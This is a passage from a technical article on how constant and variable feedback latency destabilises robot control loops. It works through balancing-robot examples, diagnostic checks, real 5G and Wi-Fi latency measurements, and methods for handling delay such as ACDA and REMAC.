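A curve that stays level can be just as misleading. Take the runaway loop with $k = 20$ as a balancing robot. Suppose that it starts with a swing of half a degree and has fallen once it leans by 20°. The table shows how its swings develop, and what the experimenter sees in a short and a long run:

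| Delay | Swing | After 1 second | After 20 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 ms | shrinks to a tenth in 0.2 s | upright | upright |
| 60 ms | shrinks to a tenth in 0.9 s | upright | upright |
| 70 ms | shrinks to a tenth in 4.0 s | upright | upright |
| 80 ms | grows tenfold in 3.1 s | upright | fallen |
| 100 ms | grows tenfold in 1.0 s | upright | fallen |

In one-second runs, the robot would stay upright at delays up to about 150 ms, twice its delay margin. In 20-second runs, it would fall at any delay above about 75 ms, and the curve would drop almost vertically. The steepness therefore depends partly on run length, and the delay at which long runs begin to fail is more informative than the slope.

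Some unstable loops never fail the task. The robot hand that returns to its target with $k = 10$ becomes unstable at a delay of 157 ms. If its motor cannot move it faster than 10 cm/s, the swings grow only to a limited size. At a delay of 200 ms, the hand settles into swinging about 1.5 cm to either side of the target. A task that accepts errors of up to 3 cm would record perfect success, although the hand never comes to rest. As the delay increases further, the swings widen gradually, so the success rate need not drop abruptly when it does fall.

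A performance curve can also stay flat as delay increases because the robot is slow, the task is easy, or waiting time is not counted. To detect a loss of stability in these cases, the experimenter has to record the motion as well as the result of each attempt.

### Four checks on the cause

A loop that has just lost stability swings with growing amplitude near its crossover frequency, which is about 3.2 Hz for the balancing robot in the table. Slower recovery gives a warning at shorter delays. Between 60 and 70 ms, the robot survives every run, but a small swing takes more than four times as long to die out. An experimenter can detect the shrinking margin before the first fall by giving the robot a light push at each delay and timing its recovery.

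Delay may be a problem even when a robot falls without swinging. If its motors are too weak to recover from a large lean, it may just fall to one side.

Slowing the target helps distinguish two causes of failure. If the robot fails because the target has moved on, the error is roughly the target's speed times the extra delay, so halving the speed should let the robot tolerate about twice as much extra delay. Instability in the robot's own control loop would persist even with a stationary target.

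Two runs with the same delay can help identify why success dropped. In one, the robot stops after each image until the resulting actions arrive. In the other, it keeps moving, using actions computed from earlier images. If success returns when the robot waits, the drop came from plans that did not account for its latest movements. If success stays low or falls further, lost time or a moving target is a more likely cause.

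The experimenter can vary gain and delay separately by scaling the policy's corrections up and down at several fixed delays. In the runaway loop with $k = 20$, reducing the gain by 30% raises the delay margin from 74 to 103 ms. Grantham and colleagues report preliminary signs of such a tradeoff in aircraft, where changing the control gearing (how far the surfaces move for a given stick movement) partly offset the effect of delay.

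Slowing a control loop can easily change both the feedback delay and the size of each movement by accident. Cui and colleagues slowed a robot arm's control loop from 20 to 5 Hz. At 20 Hz, the arm completes only about 17% of each requested movement before the next command arrives, but at 5 Hz it completes about 64%, so the same command moved the arm nearly four times as far. The interval between images also grew from 0.4 to 1.6 seconds, because OpenVLA-OFT carries out eight actions per image. Its success rate fell to 10% of normal. When they restored the 0.4-second interval by using only two actions per image, the success rate rose to 80% of normal, even though each command still moved the arm too far. Most of the loss therefore came from the combination of oversized movements and old images.

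Each cause of a drop should give its own pattern of results:

| Cause | Motion before failure | Slower target | Waiting for each plan | Lower gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lost stability | growing swings | drop at the same delay | helps if the robot can rest safely | drop usually at a longer delay |
| Moving target | steady lag behind the target | drop at a longer delay | no help, or worse | more lag |
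| Missed deadline | correct movement, too late | drop at a longer delay | worse | worse |
| Exhausted chunk | stops between chunks | less harm from each stop | no help | no consistent effect |
| Unfamiliar inputs | unusual movements, even at low speed | no consistent effect | may help | no consistent effect |

Lost stability and unfamiliar inputs can look alike when the robot waits. Delaying all the sensors together, instead of only the camera, can separate them. Each observation then shows a single real moment, as in training, but the feedback is just as late. If this restores success, the mismatch between the sensors caused the failures.

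### A balancing robot and a moving plate

Suppose the balancing robot from the table survives every 20-second run with a delay of 70 ms and none at 80 ms. At 80 ms, recordings show swings of about 3 Hz that grow tenfold every three seconds. The task has no moving target to slow down as a test, but the robot falls even when it only has to stand. It also cannot pause to wait for a plan. The experimenter then reduces the gain by 30%, and the drop in survival moves to just above 100 ms, as the formula predicts. These results are strong evidence that the collapse marks a thin delay margin.

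If the robot falls to one side without swinging, and performance drops at a longer delay when the robot starts with a smaller lean, it probably started leaning too far for its motors to recover. Stronger motors would help in that case, but lowering the gain would not.

The published results for Hopper and the G1 humanoid do not show which of these happened. Chen and colleagues tested delay and motor strength separately and in combination with other changes, but they did not scale the policy's gain at each delay. The falls are consistent with a small stability margin, which the checks above could confirm.

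The arm that places a bowl on a moving plate can lose performance just as sharply. In the tests by Wen and colleagues, 100 ms of synchronous latency nearly halved its success rate. The plate keeps moving while the arm waits for each chunk. But the arm itself stays where the image shows it until it starts to move, so it cannot overshoot by repeating its own pending movements, as the paddle did.

Latency did little harm when the plate was almost still, which supports this explanation. Letting the arm move during inference recovered only part of the lost performance, because the policy was still acting on old images. Wen and colleagues did not vary the gain, but weaker corrections would presumably leave the arm further behind.

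The two robots could therefore have almost the same degradation curve but need opposite fixes. The balancing robot can tolerate more delay if its policy reacts less strongly. The arm needs fresher images, a prediction of where the plate will be, or faster movements.

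## Variable latency in deployment

Delay tests usually add a constant delay throughout a run, but latency on a real network varies from one message to the next. A robot that tolerates a constant latency of 60 ms can still fall if a connection averaging 28 ms stalls once for less than half a second.

Engineers nevertheless plan deployments with constant-delay curves. *Scaling VLA Serving Under Robotic Execution Constraints* (2026) measured how many parcels one robot handled at several injected delays. It used the results to set a 150 ms limit on median response time and to predict the output of fleets of up to 16 robots. The prediction treats the median as a constant delay and leaves out jitter.

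### Six ways to be late

Suppose a robot exchanges messages with a server every 20 ms. Each message takes a measurement to the server and brings back a command. The latencies of eight successive messages could look like this:

| Pattern | Latency (ms) | Effect on the robot |
|---|---|---|
| Constant offset | 40, 40, 40, 40, 40, 40, 40, 40 | every command is equally old |
| Independent jitter | 20, 35, 25, 40, 20, 30, 40, 25 | the age of the commands varies at random |
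| Correlated burst | 20, 20, 120, 120, 120, 120, 20, 20 | no new command for 100 ms |
| Rare spike | 20, 20, 20, 200, 20, 20, 20, 20 | one command is missing |
| Lost packet | 20, 20, 20, lost, 20, 20, 20, 20 | one command is missing |
| Reordering | 20, 20, 50, 20, 20, 20, 20, 20 | the third command arrives after the fourth |

A latency spike does no more harm than a lost packet if newer commands can overtake the late one and the robot ignores outdated commands. But some network protocols, such as TCP, deliver everything in order, so the messages behind a late one have to wait and then arrive in a burst.

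### Two traces with the same latencies

The balancing robot, whose errors grow at a rate of 2 per second and whose policy corrects them with a gain of $k = 20$, now gets commands from a server 50 times a second and holds each one until a newer one arrives. Of the 1,000 messages sent in 20 seconds, 980 take 20 ms and 20 take 420 ms. The late messages are spread out at one per second in the first trace and come in a row in the second.

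Both traces contain the same latencies in a different order, so they have the same mean (28 ms), median (20 ms) and 99th percentile (420 ms). At 50 Hz, this loop tolerates a constant latency of up to about 64 ms. For both traces, it would therefore pass a fixed-delay test at the mean and fail one at the 99th percentile.

Suppose a bump tilts the robot by 2° just before a message is late. The first command after the bump still arrives on time, when the lean has grown to 2.08°, and pushes back at 40° per second. If the robot holds this command for a time $\tau$, in seconds, its lean in degrees is

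$$x(\tau) = 20 - 17.92\,e^{2\tau}.$$

The robot is upright after 55 ms. From then on, the old command pushes it over to the other side.

| Late messages in a row | Command held for | Lean when the next command arrives |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 ms | 0.6° |
| 5 | 120 ms | −2.8° |
| 10 | 220 ms | −7.8° |
| 15 | 320 ms | −14.0° |
| 20 | 420 ms | fallen (beyond −20°) |

In the first trace, the late message makes almost no difference, since the lean would have been 0.56° without it. In the second, the robot falls about 20 ms before the next command arrives. If its motors are strong enough, it can recover from a burst half as long.

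Percentiles describe how late the late messages are, but not whether they come together. A better measure is the age of the measurement behind the command that the robot is carrying out. If measurement $i$ leaves the robot at time $s_i$ and its command arrives after a latency $d_i$, this age at time $t$ is

$$A(t) = t - \max\{s_i : s_i + d_i \le t\}.$$

A lost message has an infinite $d_i$, so the maximum excludes it. The age peaks at 40 ms when every message is on time, at 60 ms in the first trace, and at 440 ms in the second.

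### Latency on real networks

Measurements from real networks look more like the second trace. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Assistance for Resilient Haptic Teleoperation over a 5G Network*, Kokkinis, Hernandez Herranz and Zhang (2026) had a person use a device that pushes back on the hand to steer a spaceship in a remote video game. They recorded almost 120,000 round trips in each of three conditions: a nearly idle network, a congested one, and a congested one that prioritized the game's messages.

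In *Adaptive Reinforcement Learning for Unobservable Random Delays*, Wikman, Proutiere and Broman (2026) recorded the latency of 100,000 round trips over Wi-Fi in a university library at lunchtime and another 100,000 in an office after working hours. They rounded each latency up to a multiple of 8 ms.

| Round trip (ms) | Median | 99th percentile | Longest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5G, nearly idle (Kokkinis and colleagues) | 14.8 | 29.7 | 90.7 |
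| 5G, congested | 113.2 | 520.8 | 588.6 |
| 5G, congested, with priority | 15.7 | 24.8 | 67.6 |
| Library Wi-Fi (Wikman and colleagues) | 8 | 128 | 392 |
| Office Wi-Fi | 8 | 40 | 392 |

The two Wi-Fi networks had the same median and maximum latency, but the average latency was more than twice as long in the library. Long latencies came in clusters on both networks.

On the congested 5G network, latency grew by an average of 5.5 ms per second during each game, or about 220 ms over a 40-second game, and partly recovered between games. A short test at the start of a task would therefore measure much lower latency than the operator experiences at the end. Giving the messages priority stopped this growth, even though the network was just as busy.

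Moving vehicles face longer interruptions. In *Teleoperating Autonomous Vehicles over Commercial 5G Networks*, Fezeu, Carpenter and colleagues (2025) sent recorded camera images from a car while a person drove it around Minneapolis. With three cameras, the network delay of an image once rose from 0.1 to 4 seconds, and periods of high delay could last more than 30 seconds. Delays often jumped when the car switched base stations, especially when it switched back and forth several times within seconds.

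With a single camera and strong compression, only 0.49% of images took longer than the 100 ms considered acceptable for remote driving. Fezeu and colleagues still regard this as a safety concern, because the late images may be clustered just when the operator has to step in. In a 7.5-minute drive at 30 images per second, 0.49% is about 66 images. If they were all consecutive, the operator would have no current image for more than two seconds, during which a car at 40 km/h travels 24 m.

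A connection with lower median latency can also be less predictable. *Motion-to-Motion Latency Measurement Framework for Connected and Autonomous Vehicle Teleoperation* (2025) found a median latency of 875 ms over Wi-Fi and 931 ms over 5G for a stationary, remotely operated vehicle. The middle half of the measurements spanned 198 ms over Wi-Fi but 105 ms over 5G. Most of the latency came from the vehicle's actuators, not the network.

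### When jitter does little harm

Some robots are much less sensitive to jitter than the balancing robot. *Action Chunk Scheduling for Batched Robot Policy Serving* (2026) studied robots that receive chunks of actions from a cloud server. Widening the spread of the network delay around a fixed median had little effect. Raising the median from 25 to 500 ms, without jitter, steadily lowered throughput and left robots without actions more often.

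A robot that already has a chunk of actions can keep moving while it waits for a late message, which probably explains the result. But the experiment varied only the length of the longest delays, not how close together they came. A burst of delays that lasts longer than the chunk would still stop the robot.

The effect of a delay also depends on the type of command. In *5G-NetBotSim* (2026), a joint simulation of robots and a 5G network, a late command to go to a certain point delays the robot's response but doesn't change its destination. A late velocity command can change the robot's path, because the robot replans from wherever it is when the command arrives.

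### Sending a table of future actions

One way to handle variable latency is to make it constant. The robot stores each action and carries it out only when the longest expected delay has passed. The policy's actions then take effect after a predictable delay, but the robot reacts as slowly on a good connection as on a bad one.

Wikman and colleagues instead send a table of future actions in every message. Their method is called ACDA, for actor-critic with delay adaptation. A message based on the observation at step 17 could contain these actions:

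| | On arrival | One step later | Two steps later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1: arrives at step 18 | action for step 18 | for step 19 | for step 20 |
| Row 2: arrives at step 19 | for step 19 | for step 20 | for step 21 |
| Row 3: arrives at step 20 | for step 20 | for step 21 | for step 22 |

If the message arrives at step 20, the robot uses the third row. It takes the actions in that row in order until a newer message arrives, so it still has actions to take if packets are lost. It discards a message that arrives after a newer one, or later than the last row allows. Each row needs its own actions because the robot's position at step 20 depends on what it did while the message was in transit.

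The policy therefore has to estimate those intervening actions. To fill in row 3, it assumes that the previous messages also took three steps, looks up the actions they contained, and uses a learned model to predict where those actions will take the robot. The estimate is good when latency changes slowly, but poor at the start and end of a burst.

Wikman and colleagues tested ACDA on five simulated walking and running robots under five kinds of delay. Two are simulated processes that switch between a good and a bad state. In the first, the delay is 1 or 2 steps in the good state and 22 to 24 in the bad state, which lasts 20 steps on average. In the second, the delay is 4 steps in the good state and 32 in the bad state, which lasts 32 steps on average. The third imitates a queue, where delay builds up when messages arrive faster than the network can handle them. The other two replay the Wi-Fi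 recordings in their original order.

ACDA scored highest in 23 of the 25 combinations of robot and delay when the constant-delay methods had to assume the worst case. That comparison favors ACDA, because the worst case is rare. Once Wikman and colleagues also let the other methods assume shorter delays, ACDA scored highest in 15 of 25. The results for HalfCheetah, a two-legged runner, show how much the assumption matters. The second and fourth columns give the better score of two published constant-delay methods, BPQL and VDPO:

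| Delay | Assuming the worst delay | ACDA | Assuming a shorter delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 or 22–24 steps | 4,320 | 5,984 | 5,945 |
| 4 or 32 steps | 3,664 | 4,231 | 5,425 |
| Queue | 4,661 | 5,898 | 4,858 |
| Library Wi-Fi | 4,159 | 8,369 | 8,672 |
| Office Wi-Fi | 5,348 | 8,572 | 9,279 |

With the library recording, the best constant-delay policy assumed a delay of two steps. It scored more than twice as high as the best one that assumed 16, although many messages took longer than two steps. For a runner like this, the benefit of reacting quickly most of the time can outweigh the harm of an occasional late action. Assuming a short delay can work badly for a robot that can fall. On the simulated humanoid under the first process, the better constant-delay method scored 2,658 when it assumed two steps, while ACDA scored 4,609.

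ACDA lost much of its advantage when the delays were independent. It scored highest on only two of the five robots when each message's delay was drawn separately from an earlier Wi-Fi histogram. Shuffling the delays in a recorded trace would therefore change how the methods rank.

Each score is the best of about 100 evaluations during a single training run, so small differences mean little. Every policy was evaluated under the same delay process it trained on, so the results don't show how a finished policy would handle an unfamiliar burst of delay. For the Wi-Fi recordings, the "worst" delay was the 99th percentile (16 or 5 steps) rather than the maximum of 49.

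The replay also changes how long the delays last. The recordings give latency in steps of 8 ms, but a step lasts 50 ms on Ant, the four-legged robot, so a Wi-Fi latency of 128 ms (16 steps) becomes a delay of 800 ms.

### Giving the policy a wrong delay

Some policies take an estimate of the current delay as an input, and this estimate is often wrong when network latency fluctuates. *Real-Time Robot Execution with Masked Action Chunking* tested how much such errors matter. Its method, REMAC, trains a policy to continue from actions that the robot has already committed to during inference, and the delay estimate sets the number of these actions.

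In simulation, the true delay stayed fixed while the policy received wrong values. In one condition, the value was equally likely to be correct, one step too low or one step too high. In another, it also jumped to the maximum 10% of the time. The success rates are averages over 12 tasks:

| True delay | Correct value | Off by up to one step | With 10% spikes as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 steps | 87.7% | 86.6% | 82.0% |
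| 1 step | 86.0% | 83.7% | 79.6% |
| 2 steps | 83.2% | 79.9% | 76.9% |
| 3 steps | 79.6% | 74.6% | 71.8% |
| 4 steps | 76.0% | 75.7% | 75.7% |

Performance fell gradually, by at most 8 percentage points. Real-time chunking, the earlier method for joining chunks, lost less than 2 points but started lower.

These results show that the policy tolerates a wrong estimate of the delay, but not that it tolerates variable latency, because no action in the simulation was ever later than usual. During a real latency burst, the robot acts on old observations even if the delay estimate is perfect.

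The experimenters ran the same method on a real arm, where latency did vary. When they made the latency estimate wrong by up to two steps, the arm failed one or two more times in ten attempts. In most of these failures, the estimate was too high, which made the arm pause until it ran out of time. The paper warns that the policy may fail unexpectedly if the real delay exceeds the maximum chosen for training.

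It also overstates how well rounding protects the robot from jitter. It argues that latency would have to change by more than 67 ms, the length of a step at 15 Hz, before the delay changed by a step, but this is true only if the latency starts at the edge of a step. The arm's own latency ranged from 122 to 140 ms, which crosses the boundary at 133 ms, so a change of a few milliseconds was enough. Larger changes were also common on the congested 5G network, where the middle half of the latencies spanned 243 ms.

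### Delay caused on purpose

An attacker can also cause latency. Peer-reviewed security research has shown that some inputs make perception software run much more slowly, and that interference with a wireless link can delay or block messages. Either attack can push a controller past its delay margin without altering the policy or any command it sends.

The defenses against deliberate delay are largely the same as for accidental delay. Designers can limit how long perception may take per image, give control messages priority on the network, and keep a simple controller on the robot that works without the link. Accidental bursts start at random moments, but an attacker may choose the moment, so a test for deliberate delay should start bursts when the robot is least able to cope, such as just after a push.

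### Testing with recorded traces

A test for deployment can build on these measurements:

1. Record the latency of every message where the robot will work, at busy times and over whole tasks. Number the messages so that losses and changes of order show up, and time the round trip with the robot's own clock. Add the delays of the sensors and motors.
2. Replay the trace to the frozen policy in its original order and in milliseconds. Start it at many different points, so that the bursts hit different moments of the task.
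3. Make the longest burst longer, step by step, until the robot fails. Repeat this with pushes of different sizes.
4. Compare the age of the measurements before each failure with the loop's delay margin.
5. Decide what the robot does when data are late, and run the test again with this fallback switched on.

Lengthening the burst is necessary because a recording misses rare events. If bursts occur independently at a constant rate and a recording of $N$ hours contains none of a given length, the true rate of bursts of that length could be as high as about $3/N$ per hour, at 95% confidence. Each Wi-Fi recording by Wikman and colleagues lasted about 13 minutes, so a burst that never occurred in that time could still occur about 13 times an hour.

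With a 2° tilt, the balancing robot barely stays upright after 19 consecutive late messages and falls after 20. If the longest recorded burst were five late messages, the robot could withstand one about four times as long. With a 1° tilt, it could survive about 600 ms without a new command, instead of 400 ms.

The robot can survive a long burst even though its measurements are older than its 74 ms delay margin for most of it, as long as the burst ends before the swing has grown too large. Because the margin assumes a constant delay, a varying delay can also cause instability while staying below the margin. For the robot hand, a classical theorem lowers the limit on $kT$ from 1.57 to 1.5 if the delay may vary in any way, so for $k = 10$ the longest allowable delay falls from 157 ms to 150 ms. In the worst pattern, the hand keeps acting on the measurement from the peak of each swing until that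 measurement is as old as the limit allows.

The choice of fallback can determine whether a robot fails. In the worked example, the balancing robot falls because it holds an old command for 420 ms. If it set the command to zero after 40 ms without a new one, the old command would stop pushing it over, and its lean would grow only from 0.6° to 1.3° by the time the messages returned.

A robot arm working among stationary objects can stop and wait when its next actions are late. In *VLA Handover* (2026), a simulated arm holds still when it runs out of actions before the server responds. When the average latency rose from 0.1 to 1.0 seconds, tasks took 3.6 to 5.0 seconds longer. With a smaller VLA model on the robot, which called the server only when it predicted a failure, the increase was less than 1.2 seconds, but the success rate on one set of tasks was 4 to 11 percentage points lower.

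A local controller can also share control with the operator instead of taking over only after a failure. In the spaceship game, Kokkinis and colleagues gave half the control to a learned policy that ran alongside the game and so always had the game's current state. Under congestion, this shortened the average completion time by 20.6%, though only one operator took part.
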